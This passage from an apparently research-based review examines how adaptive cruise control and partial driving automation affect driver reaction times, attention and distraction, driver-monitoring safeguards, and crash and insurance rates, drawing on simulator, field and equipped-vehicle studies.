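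The data do not show which model is right. The lower gain model fitted better overall, even after a penalty for its extra parameter, mainly because it reproduced more of the spread in reaction times. But it also predicts noticeably shorter delays when the van brakes harder, and the data showed only a slight, non-significant tendency in that direction.

The drivers' own reports fit the looming prediction model better. When asked what had first alarmed them, 27 of the 49 said ACC had not braked as they expected. One wrote, "I didn't feel or hear the car decelerate". Another 12 had noticed the gap getting too short, and nine had not noticed any failure. However, they answered after the drives and may have pieced together an explanation in hindsight.

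Both models could be partly right, and Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues present them as compatible. Keeping drivers alert should help if their arousal has fallen, but would do less if they are already alert and waiting for ACC to brake.

### Surprise in a simulator

Drivers in experiments often experience several silent failures within an hour and learn from them, whereas a driver on the road may never have experienced one before. Young (2000) staged two failures for each of 44 drivers, in which the car ahead braked and the automation did not respond. Sixteen drivers responded to the first failure and 36 to the second. In the experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues, drivers reacted faster to the second ACC failure than to the first.

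Even the first failure in that experiment was not a complete surprise, because the van had already braked eight times. Before running it, Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues had predicted the reaction times from five earlier studies in which the first braking event was meant to be unexpected. Their predictions were 0.7 to 0.9 s too long. They suggest repeated exposure and differences in driving conditions as reasons. If they are right about exposure, real drivers could react more slowly than these experiments show, with or without ACC.

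Other features of the experiments make ACC look worse. Many simulators do not move, so drivers cannot feel whether the car is slowing down. Participants have often used ACC for only a few minutes, and they may have to keep it on when they would rather turn it off. Nilsson and colleagues disabled the accelerator and asked anyone who switched ACC off too early to switch it on again. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues told drivers to switch it back on as soon as they safely could.

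On the road, a driver can switch ACC off before it gets into difficulty. *Automation and the nature of driving* (2013), a doctoral thesis from Lund University, argues that researchers who look only at measures such as reaction times risk making automation seem more dangerous than it is, because they miss how people use it. In a simulator study by Kircher, Larsson and Hultgren (2014), 29 drivers tended to take over when the automation was likely to reach its limits and to leave it on when it was likely to cope. Drivers in the rain experiment also switched ACC off more readily in rain than in dense traffic.

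These biases have opposite effects, and nobody has measured how large they are. When ACC fails without warning, drivers usually react later than they would have unaided, though the evidence that they react later is stronger than the evidence for how much later.

The effect also depends on how noticeable the event is. De Winter and Stanton found that people in a car with unreliable automation responded quickly to a stop sign, a crossing pedestrian or a braking car. But they often did not react when the automation failed at low speed, even though the automation needed their help every few minutes.

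### Warnings and displays

A driver who can predict ACC well may still need a warning when the system reaches its limit. In the looming prediction model, surprise prompts the driver to intervene. If ACC brakes at 3 m/s², as the driver expects, the driver is not surprised, even when stronger braking is needed.

*Rear-End Crash Avoidance System (RECAS) Algorithms and Alerting Strategies* (Lee, McGehee and colleagues, 2008), a simulator study for NHTSA, was the most thorough test of warnings. The study divided 60 people into five groups of 12. One group drove without ACC and received a collision warning consisting of a picture and a tone. The other four groups drove with ACC and received the same picture with a tone, a vibrating seat, a brief pulse of the brakes, or all three.

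Everyone drove at 65 mph for 35 minutes. Occasionally they got a message to press a button and count how often the number 4 appeared in a rapid series of digits. Pressing the button sometimes set off an event, so drivers were at least somewhat distracted when it began. Two of the 14 events were too severe for the ACC, which could brake at no more than 0.25 g. In one, the car ahead braked at 0.7 g, and in the other it changed lanes to reveal a vehicle doing 20 mph.

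In the severe events, drivers with ACC came no closer to a collision than those without it, and there were only four crashes in the whole experiment. ACC gave drivers a larger safety margin in milder events when the car ahead braked. With or without ACC, drivers who got all three signals at once took longer to brake after the warning than those who got only a tone, but they kept about the same safety margin as the others.

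When the car ahead braked at 0.7 g, the warning came after 0.7 s, and drivers pressed the brake about 1.2 s later. The total of about 1.9 s is well within the 4.1 s limit in the worked example. The simulated ACC took 0.3 s to respond, and a delay like that would reduce the limit to 3.6 s, still well above the drivers' total.

The study does not establish that the warnings were what helped. Lee and colleagues did not test ACC without a warning, because the standards of the time already called for one. ACC also began braking 0.5 to 1.5 s before the warning, and the simulator let drivers feel the deceleration. Lee and colleagues think this may have been critical in drawing drivers' attention back to driving. With 12 drivers per group, the study could also have missed a modest difference between ACC and unaided driving.

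The US Federal Highway Administration's *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control Human Factors Study* (2017) tested automatic braking and warnings separately. Participants drove in a string of simulated cars with cooperative ACC, which lets cars share information so they can follow each other more closely. The cars ahead then braked at up to 1 g because of a crash that the participants could not see. In the study, the system helped drivers avoid a collision when it both braked and sounded a warning.

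False warnings can also make drivers brake needlessly. Each driver in the study for NHTSA got one false collision warning, and more than half of them braked.

The more basic limitation is that ACC can only warn about problems it has detected. It can calculate that the car ahead is braking too hard for it to handle, but it cannot warn about a stopped car that its sensors have not registered. Lee and colleagues regarded undetected sensor failures as the more serious threat, and noted that field tests may contain too few of them because the test cars are new and well maintained.

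A continuous display might help with some of these failures by showing the driver what ACC is responding to before anything goes wrong. Seppelt and Lee (2007) designed one that showed time headway and time to collision as a triangle or trapezoid that changed shape. According to Nilsson and colleagues, it improved drivers' responses when ACC reached its limits. An on-road study by Stanton, Dunoyer and Leatherland (2011) also suggested that a display of what ACC is doing can improve situation awareness. A driver who sees a car ahead but none on the display has a reason to brake. But a driver who is looking away from the road may not be looking at the display either.

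### Experience and knowledge of the limits

Experience with ACC seems to reduce the delay without removing it. Of the 31 drivers in the cut-in experiment, 21 had used ACC before and 10 had not. Both groups reacted later with ACC than without it, but the added delay was significantly smaller among the experienced drivers. Those drivers had chosen or happened to use ACC, so they may have differed from the others in other ways too.

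Experience with ACC seems to help less when the hazard is a stationary vehicle, which an owner may never have encountered with ACC on. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015) describes a simulator experiment with 26 participants, some of whom already used ACC. Both users and non-users were more likely to hit a stationary vehicle when driving with ACC than without it.

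The safety margin ACC users kept was strongly related to their mental model of how ACC would behave in that situation. The same experiment found no effect of trust on how people drove with ACC. A campaign telling drivers to trust ACC less might therefore achieve little, while correcting a particular false belief could help more. But with so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of trust.

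Strand, Nilsson and colleagues (2011) concluded that people who use ACC have only rough mental models of it. Moeckli and colleagues likewise found that hardly any owners knew their system could not detect stopped vehicles. Larsson (2012) found in a survey that people become more aware of ACC's limits the longer they own it. But they learn mainly about the limits they encounter, and a rare one can go unnoticed for years.

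Telling drivers in advance when ACC may fail should fill gaps in their knowledge. Beggiato and Krems (2013) found that failures did not reduce drivers' trust in ACC or acceptance of it if the drivers had been warned that failures might occur. This suggests that carmakers could describe the system's limits frankly without putting people off, but it does not show that informed drivers brake sooner.

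The experiment with the stationary queue gives a reason for doubt. Nilsson and colleagues report that the drivers had been told what the ACC could not do, yet five out of ten still hit the queue. De Winter and colleagues put the number at four. The drivers who hit the queue did not recognise, in the few seconds available, that what they had been told applied to the cars in front of them.

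## What changes when the car also steers

A driver using ACC alone still has to steer, which is hard to do without looking at the road. Partial automation also steers. The driver is still supposed to watch the road, but the car will usually stay in its lane if the driver looks away for ten seconds.

### Why steering keeps a driver's eyes on the road

A car 1.85 m wide in a 3.65 m lane has 0.9 m to spare on each side. If it points half a degree away from the direction of the road at 30 m/s, it drifts sideways at 0.26 m/s and reaches the edge of the lane in 3.4 s. At a full degree, it takes 1.7 s. If the driver enters a gentle bend with a radius of 1,000 m and does not turn the wheel, the car reaches the edge in 1.4 s.

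Carsten, Lai and colleagues (2012) explain in *Control task substitution in semi-automated driving* why steering demands more looking than speed control does. Holding a speed or a gap on a motorway mostly means correcting errors as they appear, which is why ACC can do it. Steering also requires the driver to read the road ahead and turn at the right moment. Drivers also seem to want more margin when steering. In an experiment that Carsten and colleagues cite, drivers on bends typically kept at least 2.5 to 2.9 s away from crossing the lane edge, more than the smallest time to collision they usually accept behind another car. Once the car steers itself, the driver only has to check for a vehicle ahead and, if none is close, may feel free to look elsewhere for a while.

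Automatic steering also removes some hazards. In the invented example, ACC left 100 hazards per million miles uncovered, and drivers could become 1.5 times as likely to miss them before the safety benefit disappeared. If 30 of those hazards involve drifting out of the lane and automatic steering handles them all, drivers could become about 2.1 times as likely to miss the other 70 before the benefit disappeared. However, automatic steering makes it much easier for drivers to stop paying attention.

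### ACC with and without automatic steering

Carsten and colleagues tested the two kinds of control separately in a moving simulator at the University of Leeds. Forty-nine people drove the same 55 miles of motorway three times. They could bring a magazine, a snack, a puzzle or a DVD, and use them when they felt comfortable. Everyone drove manually first. In the second drive, 25 people had ACC and the other 24 had automatic steering but controlled their own speed. In the third drive, everyone had both.

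| Share of the drive with a DVD running | Manual | One system | Both systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group that had ACC in the second drive | 3.5% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Group that had automatic steering in the second drive | 1.6% | 18.0% | 43.7% |

De Winter and colleagues pooled the two groups to get 32.5% for both systems, but took their 4.0% for ACC from one group. Among the people who used ACC, the figure rose from 4.0% to 23.1% after steering was added, a smaller but still large increase.

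Eating followed a different pattern. In the ACC group, the number of times someone ate rose from 9 to 17 with ACC, then fell to 14 when the car also steered. This fits the explanation, because a driver can eat while watching the road. But drivers did look at the road ahead significantly less with ACC than without it, and less again when the car also steered, even among the 24 people who never turned on a DVD.

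The experiment probably exaggerates how readily people would watch a film on a real motorway. The experimenters told participants that the automation was 100% reliable, and the drive with both systems always came last, after participants had driven the same road twice. The ACC also had no car ahead to follow, so the results may not hold for ACC in traffic. In the second drive, the gap between 4.0% and 18.0% could arise by chance about one time in eleven.

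Llaneras, Salinger and Green (2013), in *Human Factors Issues Associated with Limited Ability Autonomous Driving Systems*, found a similar contrast in real cars on a test track. According to counts given by De Winter and colleagues, when the car also steered, 10 of 12 drivers reached into a rear compartment, 8 ate, and 6 texted or emailed. With ACC alone, only one or two of the 12 did these things. The drives with automatic steering were about twice as long, but doubling the time would be expected to raise two drivers in 12 to only about four, so the extra time does not explain the difference. The system did not monitor drivers or restrict what they did, unlike many systems now on sale.

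### Emergencies

Strand, Nilsson and colleagues (2014), in *Semi-automated versus highly automated driving in critical situations caused by automation failures*, tested what happens when the automation fails to brake properly for a car ahead. Their 36 participants drove in a moving simulator, half with ACC alone and half with ACC and automatic steering, and got no warning of the failures. According to de Winter and colleagues, 43% of the outcomes with automatic steering were collisions, versus 22% with ACC alone. A collision here meant passing the point where the driver could no longer avoid the other car.

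If each of the 18 drivers in a group experienced three failures, these percentages would fit 23 and 12 out of 54. In that case, a few drivers who responded badly every time could account for much of the gap. Strand and colleagues also found that people coped worse when braking failed completely than when it was just too weak. The earlier Swedish experiment with ACC had found more crashes after weak braking, so such results seem to depend a good deal on the details of the event.

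Other experiments had mixed results. In Young's experiment with 44 drivers, almost the same number responded to a silent failure with ACC alone (27) as when the car also steered (25). In the traffic-light study by Martens and others, 30% of drivers ran the red light when the car also steered, compared with 13% with ACC alone and 58% in manual driving.

Merat and Jamson (2009), in *Is drivers' situation awareness influenced by a highly automated driving scenario?*, had 39 people follow a car at 40 mph in the Leeds simulator, with their hands and feet off the controls for half of the route. The car ahead sometimes braked at 6 m/s², more than the automation could match. Drivers braked 0.4 s after the car ahead when driving manually and 1.9 s after it when the automation was on, even though they had been told to keep supervising and an alarm warned them when the automation reached its limit.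 The extra 1.5 s is within the 0.6 to 1.9 s range found with ACC alone. The events differ too much for a close comparison, but automatic steering does not obviously make people slower to brake than ACC alone does.

Automatic steering may make drivers less likely to steer out of trouble. Most drivers who avoided a crash after an ACC failure in the Swedish simulator changed lane, but with partial automation the car also steers. De Winter and colleagues describe a truck simulator study in which drivers changed lane after 17% of unexpected hard brakings when the truck steered itself, compared with 34% in manual driving. But in another experiment, in which drivers approached a traffic cone and had no other task, 41 out of 50 changed lane before the cone with automation and 42 without.

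### Eyes and phones on the road

Most studies of partial automation on real roads compare it with manual driving and leave out ACC. *Multitasking while Driving* (2023) is an exception. It used data from customers' cars to study how drivers look at a central touchscreen. Compared with manual driving, the average glance at the screen was 12% longer with ACC and 36% longer when the car also steered. The odds that a glance lasted more than two seconds, long enough to cover 60 m at 30 m/s, were 1.6 times as high with ACC and 3.6 times as high with automatic steering as well. Drivers use both systems mainly on quieter, open roads, which may explain part of both increases but is less likely to explain the difference between them.

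Studies disagree on whether Tesla owners look at the road less when they use Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation. Lennox and colleagues report that Morando and others found drivers looking at the road ahead 64% of the time with Autopilot and 76% of the time in manual driving. (Lennox and colleagues call these percentages of glances, but they are presumably percentages of time, because two glances in a row cannot both be at the road ahead.) Shutko and others found that drivers kept their eyes on the road 89% of the time with Autopilot, which the researchers considered normal for manual driving.

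The two sets of figures are less comparable than they look. Morando and others studied the moments around drivers' decisions to switch Autopilot off. Drivers who have just taken over often have a reason to look ahead, such as an exit or a slower car, so the 76% may be higher than the figure for ordinary manual driving. Shutko and others filmed 16 owners who used Autopilot every day, but the filming lasted only three days and the owners knew about it. Their benchmark for normal glance behavior came partly from older research on other drivers. They also found that glances away from the road resembled those of people tuning a radio while driving manually. Those people are fairly distracted, so the 89% is less reassuring than it seems.

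In a further study, *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) examined how 16 Tesla owners behaved when they switched on Autopilot on free-flowing highways. Glances down and towards the centre screen rose above 18% immediately afterwards, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%. Because the change was so sudden, these drivers seem to have been using the freedom the system gave them rather than gradually losing vigilance, which was Bainbridge's worry.

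Experience may explain why other studies disagree. *Understanding the Impact of Technology*, a report for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety by researchers at Virginia Tech, found that the car owners in AAA's comparison had 80% higher odds of doing a visual or manual task with ACC and lane keeping on together than with them off. If drivers did such tasks 10% of the time without the systems, that would mean about 17% with them. The borrowers were more likely to do other tasks when driving manually. Lennox and colleagues point out that some of this research mixes lane centring with simpler systems that only nudge the car back when it nears a line. Those systems leave most of the steering to the driver, so including them would make the effect of partial automation look smaller.

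*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) followed ten people who were new to a Volvo with partial automation. The longer they used the automation, the more likely they were to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel. With ACC alone, they did so about as often as in manual driving, or less often. *Rinse and repeat*, the later study by Reagan and colleagues, reanalysed this group and added two more groups.

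| Share of highway time on tasks that need eyes and hands | Manual | ACC | Partial automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 7.6% | 5.7% |
| Group A, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.8% | 18.8% |
| Group B, weeks 1–2 | 12.8% | 14.7% | 7.4% |
| Group B, weeks 3–4 | 9.6% | 16.3% | 24.7% |
| Group C, weeks 1–2 | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% |
| Group C, weeks 3–4 | 18.7% | 17.9% | 33.7% |

In the last two weeks, all three groups spent at least 1.5 times as much of their time on non-driving tasks when using partial automation as when using ACC. At first, groups A and B had done fewer of these tasks with partial automation than in manual driving. The system could therefore appear to make people more attentive in a short trial with new users and less attentive in a longer one.

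However, the later figures for groups A and B come from very little driving. Group A used partial automation for only an hour in the last two weeks, and group B for about 36 minutes. The increase in phone use is especially uncertain. Group A handled a phone for 6.3% of that hour, which is a little under four minutes, or about seven occasions at an average of 33 s each. Group B never handled a phone with partial automation in those weeks, and group C did so for only 0.4% of the time, less than in manual driving. Total time on other tasks did increase in all three groups by the end, but in group B that time went mostly to activities such as eating and grooming.

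Group C drove with partial automation for 26 hours, so its result rests on more data, though from only nine people. Its training also emphasised the benefits of the systems, while the other groups' training focused more on the limits. Reagan and colleagues could not separate the effect of the training from the effects of software updates and longer highway driving.

Drivers who do more other tasks do not necessarily find driving easier, because watching a system that might make a mistake in real traffic can itself be work. Reagan and colleagues describe experiments by McDonnell and others that measured workload on real highways. New users had about the same workload with partial automation as without it. After six weeks of using the cars as their own, their workload was higher with the system on than in manual driving. The 2014 review, by contrast, found a large drop in workload, mostly in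 simulators.

### How the car checks on the driver

Nothing forces the driver of a partly automated car to look at the road, so carmakers add sensors to check that the driver is paying attention. A torque sensor detects whether someone is applying force to the steering wheel, but not where the driver is looking. A driver can pass this check with one hand while reading a phone held in the other. A camera facing the driver can track the head or eyes. Hands-free systems rely on cameras because the driver can let go of the wheel.

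In *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) sets out what it thinks a car should do and reports its tests of 14 systems. It times the car's response from when the driver looks away from the road or is not ready to steer.

| Time limit | What IIHS requires | Distance covered at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
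| 10 s | Two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a visual warning | 300 m |
| 20 s | A third kind of alert, or the start of an emergency slowdown | 600 m |
| 35 s | An emergency slowdown | 1,050 m |

If the driver still does not respond, the car should also call for help and keep the automation off for the rest of the drive.

Of the 14 systems, Lexus Teammate earned an "acceptable" rating, two earned "marginal" and 11 earned "poor". None met every requirement for monitoring the driver. Ford's came very close, but did not detect when the driver's hands were holding a foam block the size of a phone. BMW's did not react when testers covered the camera or the driver's face, and the Mercedes-Benz had no driver-monitoring camera. With the driver looking away and both hands full, the Lexus sounded an alert after 4 s and began to slow down after 16 s. Seven systems had not given two kinds of alert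 after 15 s. Only General Motors' Super Cruise met all the requirements for responding when the driver ignores the alerts.

IIHS rated the design of these safeguards, not their effect on drivers or crashes, so a good rating does not show that drivers of that car pay more attention. The first alert can also come too late. If a driver looked away four seconds before reaching a stopped car, even the Lexus would not sound an alert until it reached that car. Reminders can help mainly by discouraging long or repeated lapses, so that the driver is more likely to be looking when a hazard appears.

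### Do reminders work?

In the Volvo trial, more insistent reminders to hold the wheel may have changed what drivers did with their hands, but there is no sign that they kept drivers' eyes on the road. Group A drove before a software update and group C after it. The update replaced a plain reminder with one that turned red and sounded increasingly urgent tones. In the last two weeks, group A had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of the time with partial automation, and for 11 s at a stretch on average. For group C, the figures were 2.0% and 4 s. The update also let drivers steer more without switching off the lane centring, which may have helped to keep their hands on the wheel. Group C still spent a third of its time on tasks that need eyes and hands.

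Reminders designed to keep drivers watching the road can work, but drivers who are watching can still crash. Victor and others (2018) found that reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel while the automation drove. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers crashed into a car or a bag in their path while looking straight at it. Explicit instructions about the system's limits did not prevent these crashes. The drivers apparently expected the car to deal with the object.

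De Winter and colleagues describe an experiment by Damböck and others that fits this explanation. It measured the time from drivers' first glance at a hazard until they pressed the brake. When the car ahead braked hard and the automation failed, drivers took 1.60 s, compared with 0.85 s in manual driving. When a wild animal ran onto the road, they took 1.51 s, compared with 0.94 s. Because timing began only once drivers had seen the hazard, looking away cannot explain the delay, and camera monitoring would not have removed it.

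These results resemble those from studies of silent ACC failures, in which many drivers said they had been waiting for the car to brake. A camera can detect that the driver is looking at a stopped car, but not whether the driver realises that the automation is going to drive into it.

### Hands-free systems in traffic

AAA (2025) tested hands-free and hands-on systems in heavy traffic, where the cars averaged about 21 mph. The automation did something wrong or inadequate every 3.2 miles, or about every nine minutes, and the driver had to intervene in 85% of these events. The most common problem was a poor response to a car cutting in, with one such response every 8.6 miles. The next was poor lane centring, every 11.3 miles. ACC alone cannot make this second kind of error, because the driver is steering.

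A driver who has to step in every eleven minutes gets plenty of practice and has little reason to trust the car blindly. On an open highway, speeds are higher and failures are probably rarer, which may make supervision harder, as Koopman and Osyk argued. The fatal crashes the NTSB investigated in 2026 involved Ford's hands-free system and stationary vehicles. Ford was among the few carmakers whose attention reminders met all of the IIHS requirements, although the cars that crashed may have had different software from those the IIHS tested. A few crashes cannot establish how risky the system is, but they show that meeting these requirements does not rule out such a crash.

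### Rules for driver monitoring

UN Regulation No. 171, which took effect in 2024, covers driver control assistance systems, a category that includes partial automation. It requires the car to monitor whether the driver is engaged and to give escalating warnings if not. Countries that apply UN vehicle regulations, including those in the European Union, can use it to approve new cars. The United States does not apply it. Reagan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, without regulations, ratings such as those from IIHS might encourage better safeguards.

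According to Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026), China was considering tighter oversight after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi car. A Swedish transport authority recommended voting against the Europe-wide release of Tesla's supervised self-driving software unless Tesla removed the software's ability to exceed speed limits. In June 2026, a UN forum approved rules for automated driving systems, but these apply to cars that drive themselves and do not settle how closely a driver must watch a supervised system.

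### Which ACC results still apply

Partial automation includes ACC, so findings about how ACC behaves should carry over. The car keeps the same gap whether or not it also steers, and a sensor that ignores a stationary vehicle will ignore it in either mode. Drivers' tendency to wait for the automation to act also seems to carry over, since experiments have found it with and without automatic steering.

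Findings about attention with ACC do not carry over to partial automation, which also steers. ACC has a small and inconsistent effect on where drivers look, and the need to steer limits that effect. Experienced users of partial automation usually look away from the road more and do more other tasks than they would with ACC, though the evidence comes from small groups and varies between them. Crash rates from staged ACC failures may also be too low for partial automation, because many of the drivers who avoided a crash did so by steering.

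Partial automation could still be at least as safe as ACC. If Morando's figures are right, drivers look away from the road ahead 36% of the time with Autopilot and 24% without it, or 1.5 times as much. If drivers missed hazards only while looking away, their miss rate would also be 1.5 times as high. In the invented example, that is just enough to cancel the benefit of ACC alone, but with automatic steering the miss rate would have to be 2.1 times as high to cancel the benefit. However, drivers also miss hazards they are looking at, and they spend some of their time looking away to check mirrors, so glance data cannot show which system is safer.

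## Crash and insurance records of cars fitted with the systems

Police and insurance records count real crashes. For ACC and partial automation, however, researchers can mostly use them only to compare cars that have a system with cars that lack it, whether or not the driver had switched it on.

### How an equipped comparison works

Two cars of the same model and year can have different options, so analysts ask the carmaker which individual cars left the factory with which systems. They then look up those cars' identification numbers in crash reports or insurance claims. To turn the counts into rates, they divide by miles driven or by insured vehicle years. (One insured vehicle year is one car insured for a year, or two cars insured for six months each.) The two rates give a rate ratio:

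rate ratio = crash rate of cars with the system / crash rate of cars without it.

A ratio of 0.80 means 20% fewer crashes with the system.

The two groups may also differ in their drivers, states and model years, so analysts adjust for these with a regression model. In simplified form, the model assumes that

expected crashes = miles × base rate × state factor × model-year factor × driver factor × system factor,

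and finds the factors that best fit the counts. The system factor is the adjusted rate ratio.

Differences between drivers can have a large effect on crash rates. In Cicchino's study of Nissan Rogue rear-end crashes on highways, drivers under 25 had 2.47 times the crash rate of drivers aged 25 to 64, and drivers aged 65 or over had half the rate of that middle group. If young drivers covered 10% of the miles in one group of cars and none in the other, that alone could give the first group a crash rate about 15% higher.

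Each estimate comes with a 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true ratio in about 95 of 100 such studies if the model were right. The width of the interval depends mainly on the number of crashes in the smaller group. Rogues with partial automation had 73 rear-end crashes on highways, or 8.9 per 100 million miles. Those with AEB alone had 422, or 11.7 per 100 million miles. The unadjusted ratio is 0.76, and chance variation in the two counts gives an interval of

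0.76 × e^(±1.96 × √(1/73 + 1/422)) = 0.59 to 0.98.

After adjustment, Cicchino found a ratio of 0.74, with an interval of 0.55 to 1.00. Her interval is wider partly because her model allows for more variation in crash counts than chance alone would produce, but the model does not account for possible differences in driving between people who buy the system and people who don't.

### Insurance claims

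The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, has claims data from insurers that cover 85% of private passenger vehicles in the United States. The most relevant claims are for property damage liability, which pays for damage a driver does to other people's vehicles and property. A driver who runs into the car ahead usually causes such a claim. Collision coverage, which pays for damage to the driver's own car, is less specific to this type of crash.

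IIHS (2024) reports that the Highway Loss Data Institute found 8% fewer property damage claims for 2017–19 Nissan Rogues with automatic emergency braking than for those without it. Adding adaptive cruise control or partial automation brought no further reduction. Collision claims changed little with any of the systems.

The results were different for BMW and Mini cars. HLDI's *2013–17 BMW collision avoidance features* (2021) compared cars fitted with various equipment packages to cars of the same series and model year that had none of them. The table gives the change in claims, with the 95% interval in brackets.

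| Equipment on BMW and Mini cars | Damage to others' property | Injuries to others |
|---|---|---|
| AEB | −13% (−16 to −10) | −19% (−26 to −11) |
| AEB and ACC | −25% (−35 to −13) | −26% (−49 to +7) |
| AEB and partial automation | −25% (−29 to −21) | −31% (−40 to −21) |

Property damage claims were about 14% lower with AEB and ACC than with AEB alone. The interval for ACC is wide because cars with ACC but no automatic steering accounted for less than 1% of the 8 million insured vehicle years in the study. But the cars with partial automation also had ACC, and their interval does not overlap with the one for AEB alone, so the extra reduction is unlikely to be due to chance. Automatic steering does not seem to have reduced claims any further.

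Cicchino found that BMWs with ACC also had better automatic emergency braking (AEB). These cars combined a radar and a camera, and their AEB worked over a wider range of speeds. On some models, AEB worked only up to 35 mph without ACC but at all speeds with it. The extra reduction could therefore come from ACC, the better AEB or both, so she decided not to analyse BMW's rear-end crashes.

The Rogue's AEB did not differ systematically between cars with and without partial automation, and HLDI found no benefit beyond AEB for that model. This makes it more likely that BMW's better AEB accounts for much of the difference, although the two carmakers' systems and customers also differ in other ways.

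Claims data can give only a rough answer to this question because they don't record the type of crash or road. Backing into a neighbour's car leads to a property damage claim, just as hitting a queue on the motorway does, and low-speed bumps are much more common than motorway crashes. Even a large benefit on motorways might therefore barely show up in the total.

### Looking only at highway crashes

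Cicchino examined whether there was such a benefit that the insurance totals didn't show. She took police-reported crashes of the same Nissan and BMW models from 17 states between 2013 and 2022, and kept only the kinds that the systems might prevent, such as running into the car ahead.

She then sorted the crashes by type of road. Where a report gave coordinates, she matched them to a federal road map, accepting a match within 18 m. Otherwise she used the state's description of the road. The highways in her main analysis were interstates, freeways and other expressways, where drivers mostly use these systems.

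Mileage came from odometer readings that garages, inspectors and sellers had recorded. HLDI divided the distance between two readings by the number of days between them to get the average miles per day, then multiplied that average by the number of days that cars of that kind were insured. This gives the total distance driven but not where people drove.

| Rear-end crashes of the Nissan Rogue per 100 million miles on all roads | On highways | On other roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
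|---|---|---|
| No AEB | 15.9 | 18.1 |
| AEB | 11.7 | 12.0 |
| AEB and ACC | 10.7 | 12.1 |
| AEB and partial automation | 8.9 | 6.6 |

These rates are unadjusted, and adjustment can change a result considerably. The raw rates on highways suggest that AEB prevented 26% of rear-end crashes, but the adjusted estimate is 49%. All the cars without AEB were from 2017, because Nissan made it standard in 2018. The model estimated that 2017 cars had lower crash rates than 2019 cars for other reasons, so the raw comparison understated AEB's effect.

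The adjusted figure for AEB is credible because other studies also find that it roughly halves rear-end crashes.

### The check on slow roads

The gap between cars with partial automation and cars with AEB alone was 26% on highways, but Cicchino found a larger gap, 43%, on slow roads (rate ratio 0.57, interval 0.41 to 0.80). Drivers seldom use partial automation on slow roads, so the gap there should be close to zero if the automation explained the highway gap.

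Nissan's adaptive cruise control works at low speeds, and below 37 mph the car also steers if it has another car to follow. But a system can only prevent crashes while it is on. To cut rear-end crashes by 43%, even a perfect system would have to be on in 43% of the situations that would otherwise lead to one. In a field test of Volvos, drivers had partial automation on for an average of only 8 to 20% of their miles on highways, where they would be expected to use it most.

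The cars with ACC alone give another reason for doubt. At low speeds, ACC is the part of partial automation that could prevent a rear-end crash, since steering within the lane does not stop the car from hitting the one ahead. Yet the raw rate on slow roads was 12.1 with ACC and 12.0 with AEB alone. Something about the cars or their owners, unrelated to the automation, probably explains why the cars with partial automation crashed so much less on these roads.

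The two ratios are too imprecise to show whether the system made things better or worse on highways. If these cars and owners would have had a ratio of 0.57 without the system, then the 0.74 on highways is 1.3 times as high as expected, which would mean the system made things worse. A rough interval for that 1.3 runs from 0.8 to 2.0.

Differences in where people drive could also create this pattern. Suppose drivers with AEB alone covered 30% of their miles on highways and 30% on slow roads, while those with partial automation covered 35% and 25%. Correcting for this would change the highway ratio from 0.74 to 0.63 and the slow-road ratio from 0.57 to 0.68. The gap would then be slightly larger on highways, as expected if the system helps. Such a difference is plausible because people who drive a lot on highways have more reason to buy the system. Cicchino names it as a limitation of her study.

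Even with this correction, cars with partial automation have about a third fewer rear-end crashes on roads where drivers rarely use the automation. The system therefore cannot account for the whole 26%, but this check could not detect a small benefit or harm on highways.

### Lane departures and headlights

Partial automation might also prevent crashes by keeping the car in its lane. Many cars already have lane departure prevention, which steers the car back when it starts to leave the lane. Cicchino compared cars that had both systems with cars that had only lane departure prevention. She counted single-vehicle crashes, such as running off the road, and sideswipes between cars going the same way. She left out drivers who were changing lanes, merging or turning, to focus on unintended departures.

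| Lane-departure crashes, partial automation compared with lane departure prevention alone | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan Rogue, highways | 0.75 | 0.56–1.00 |
| Nissan Rogue, slow roads | 0.69 | 0.51–0.93 |
| Nissan Rogue, highways at dawn, dusk or night | 0.57 | 0.35–0.94 |
| BMW and Mini, highways | 0.89 | 0.68–1.17 |

The Rogue again did at least as well on slow roads as on highways. Its advantage on highways was also greater in poor light. Before adjustment, cars with partial automation had 12% fewer lane-departure crashes than cars without it in daylight and 41% fewer at dawn, dusk or night. There is no reason for automatic steering to work better in the dark, but headlights matter more then.

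IIHS had rated some of these Rogues' headlights poor and others acceptable. The crash data do not show which headlights each car had, but IIHS reports that cars with partial automation were more likely to have acceptable ones. In other IIHS research, acceptable headlights cut single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15% compared with poor ones. If every Rogue with partial automation had the better headlights and none of the others did, the expected ratio at night from headlights alone would be about 0.85. The estimate of 0.57 is much lower, but it is based on only 21 crashes among the cars with partial automation, and its interval includes 0.85.

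Headlights may therefore explain part of the difference in lane departures, but they are a poor explanation for the difference in rear-end crashes, because drivers can see the tail lights ahead of them. These owners or their driving presumably differed in some other way.

For BMW, the difference between partial automation and lane departure prevention alone was not statistically significant on either kind of road, by day or at night. This is weak evidence against a benefit, because the cars with partial automation had only 72 lane-departure crashes on highways. The confidence interval for those crashes runs from 32% fewer to 17% more, which includes the Rogue's result.

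The BMW analysis also adjusted for high-beam assist, which switches the main beams on and off automatically. Cars with it had 17% more lane-departure crashes on highways, with an interval of 4 to 31%. Cicchino had not expected this, because high-beam assist had reduced crashes in another carmaker's cars. The increase could be a real effect, but it seems more likely that people who chose the option differed from the others or drove more at night. If so, differences between owners can produce a statistically significant effect of 17% in this kind of study, which is larger than most plausible effects of ACC on a car's overall crash rate.

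### Who buys the systems

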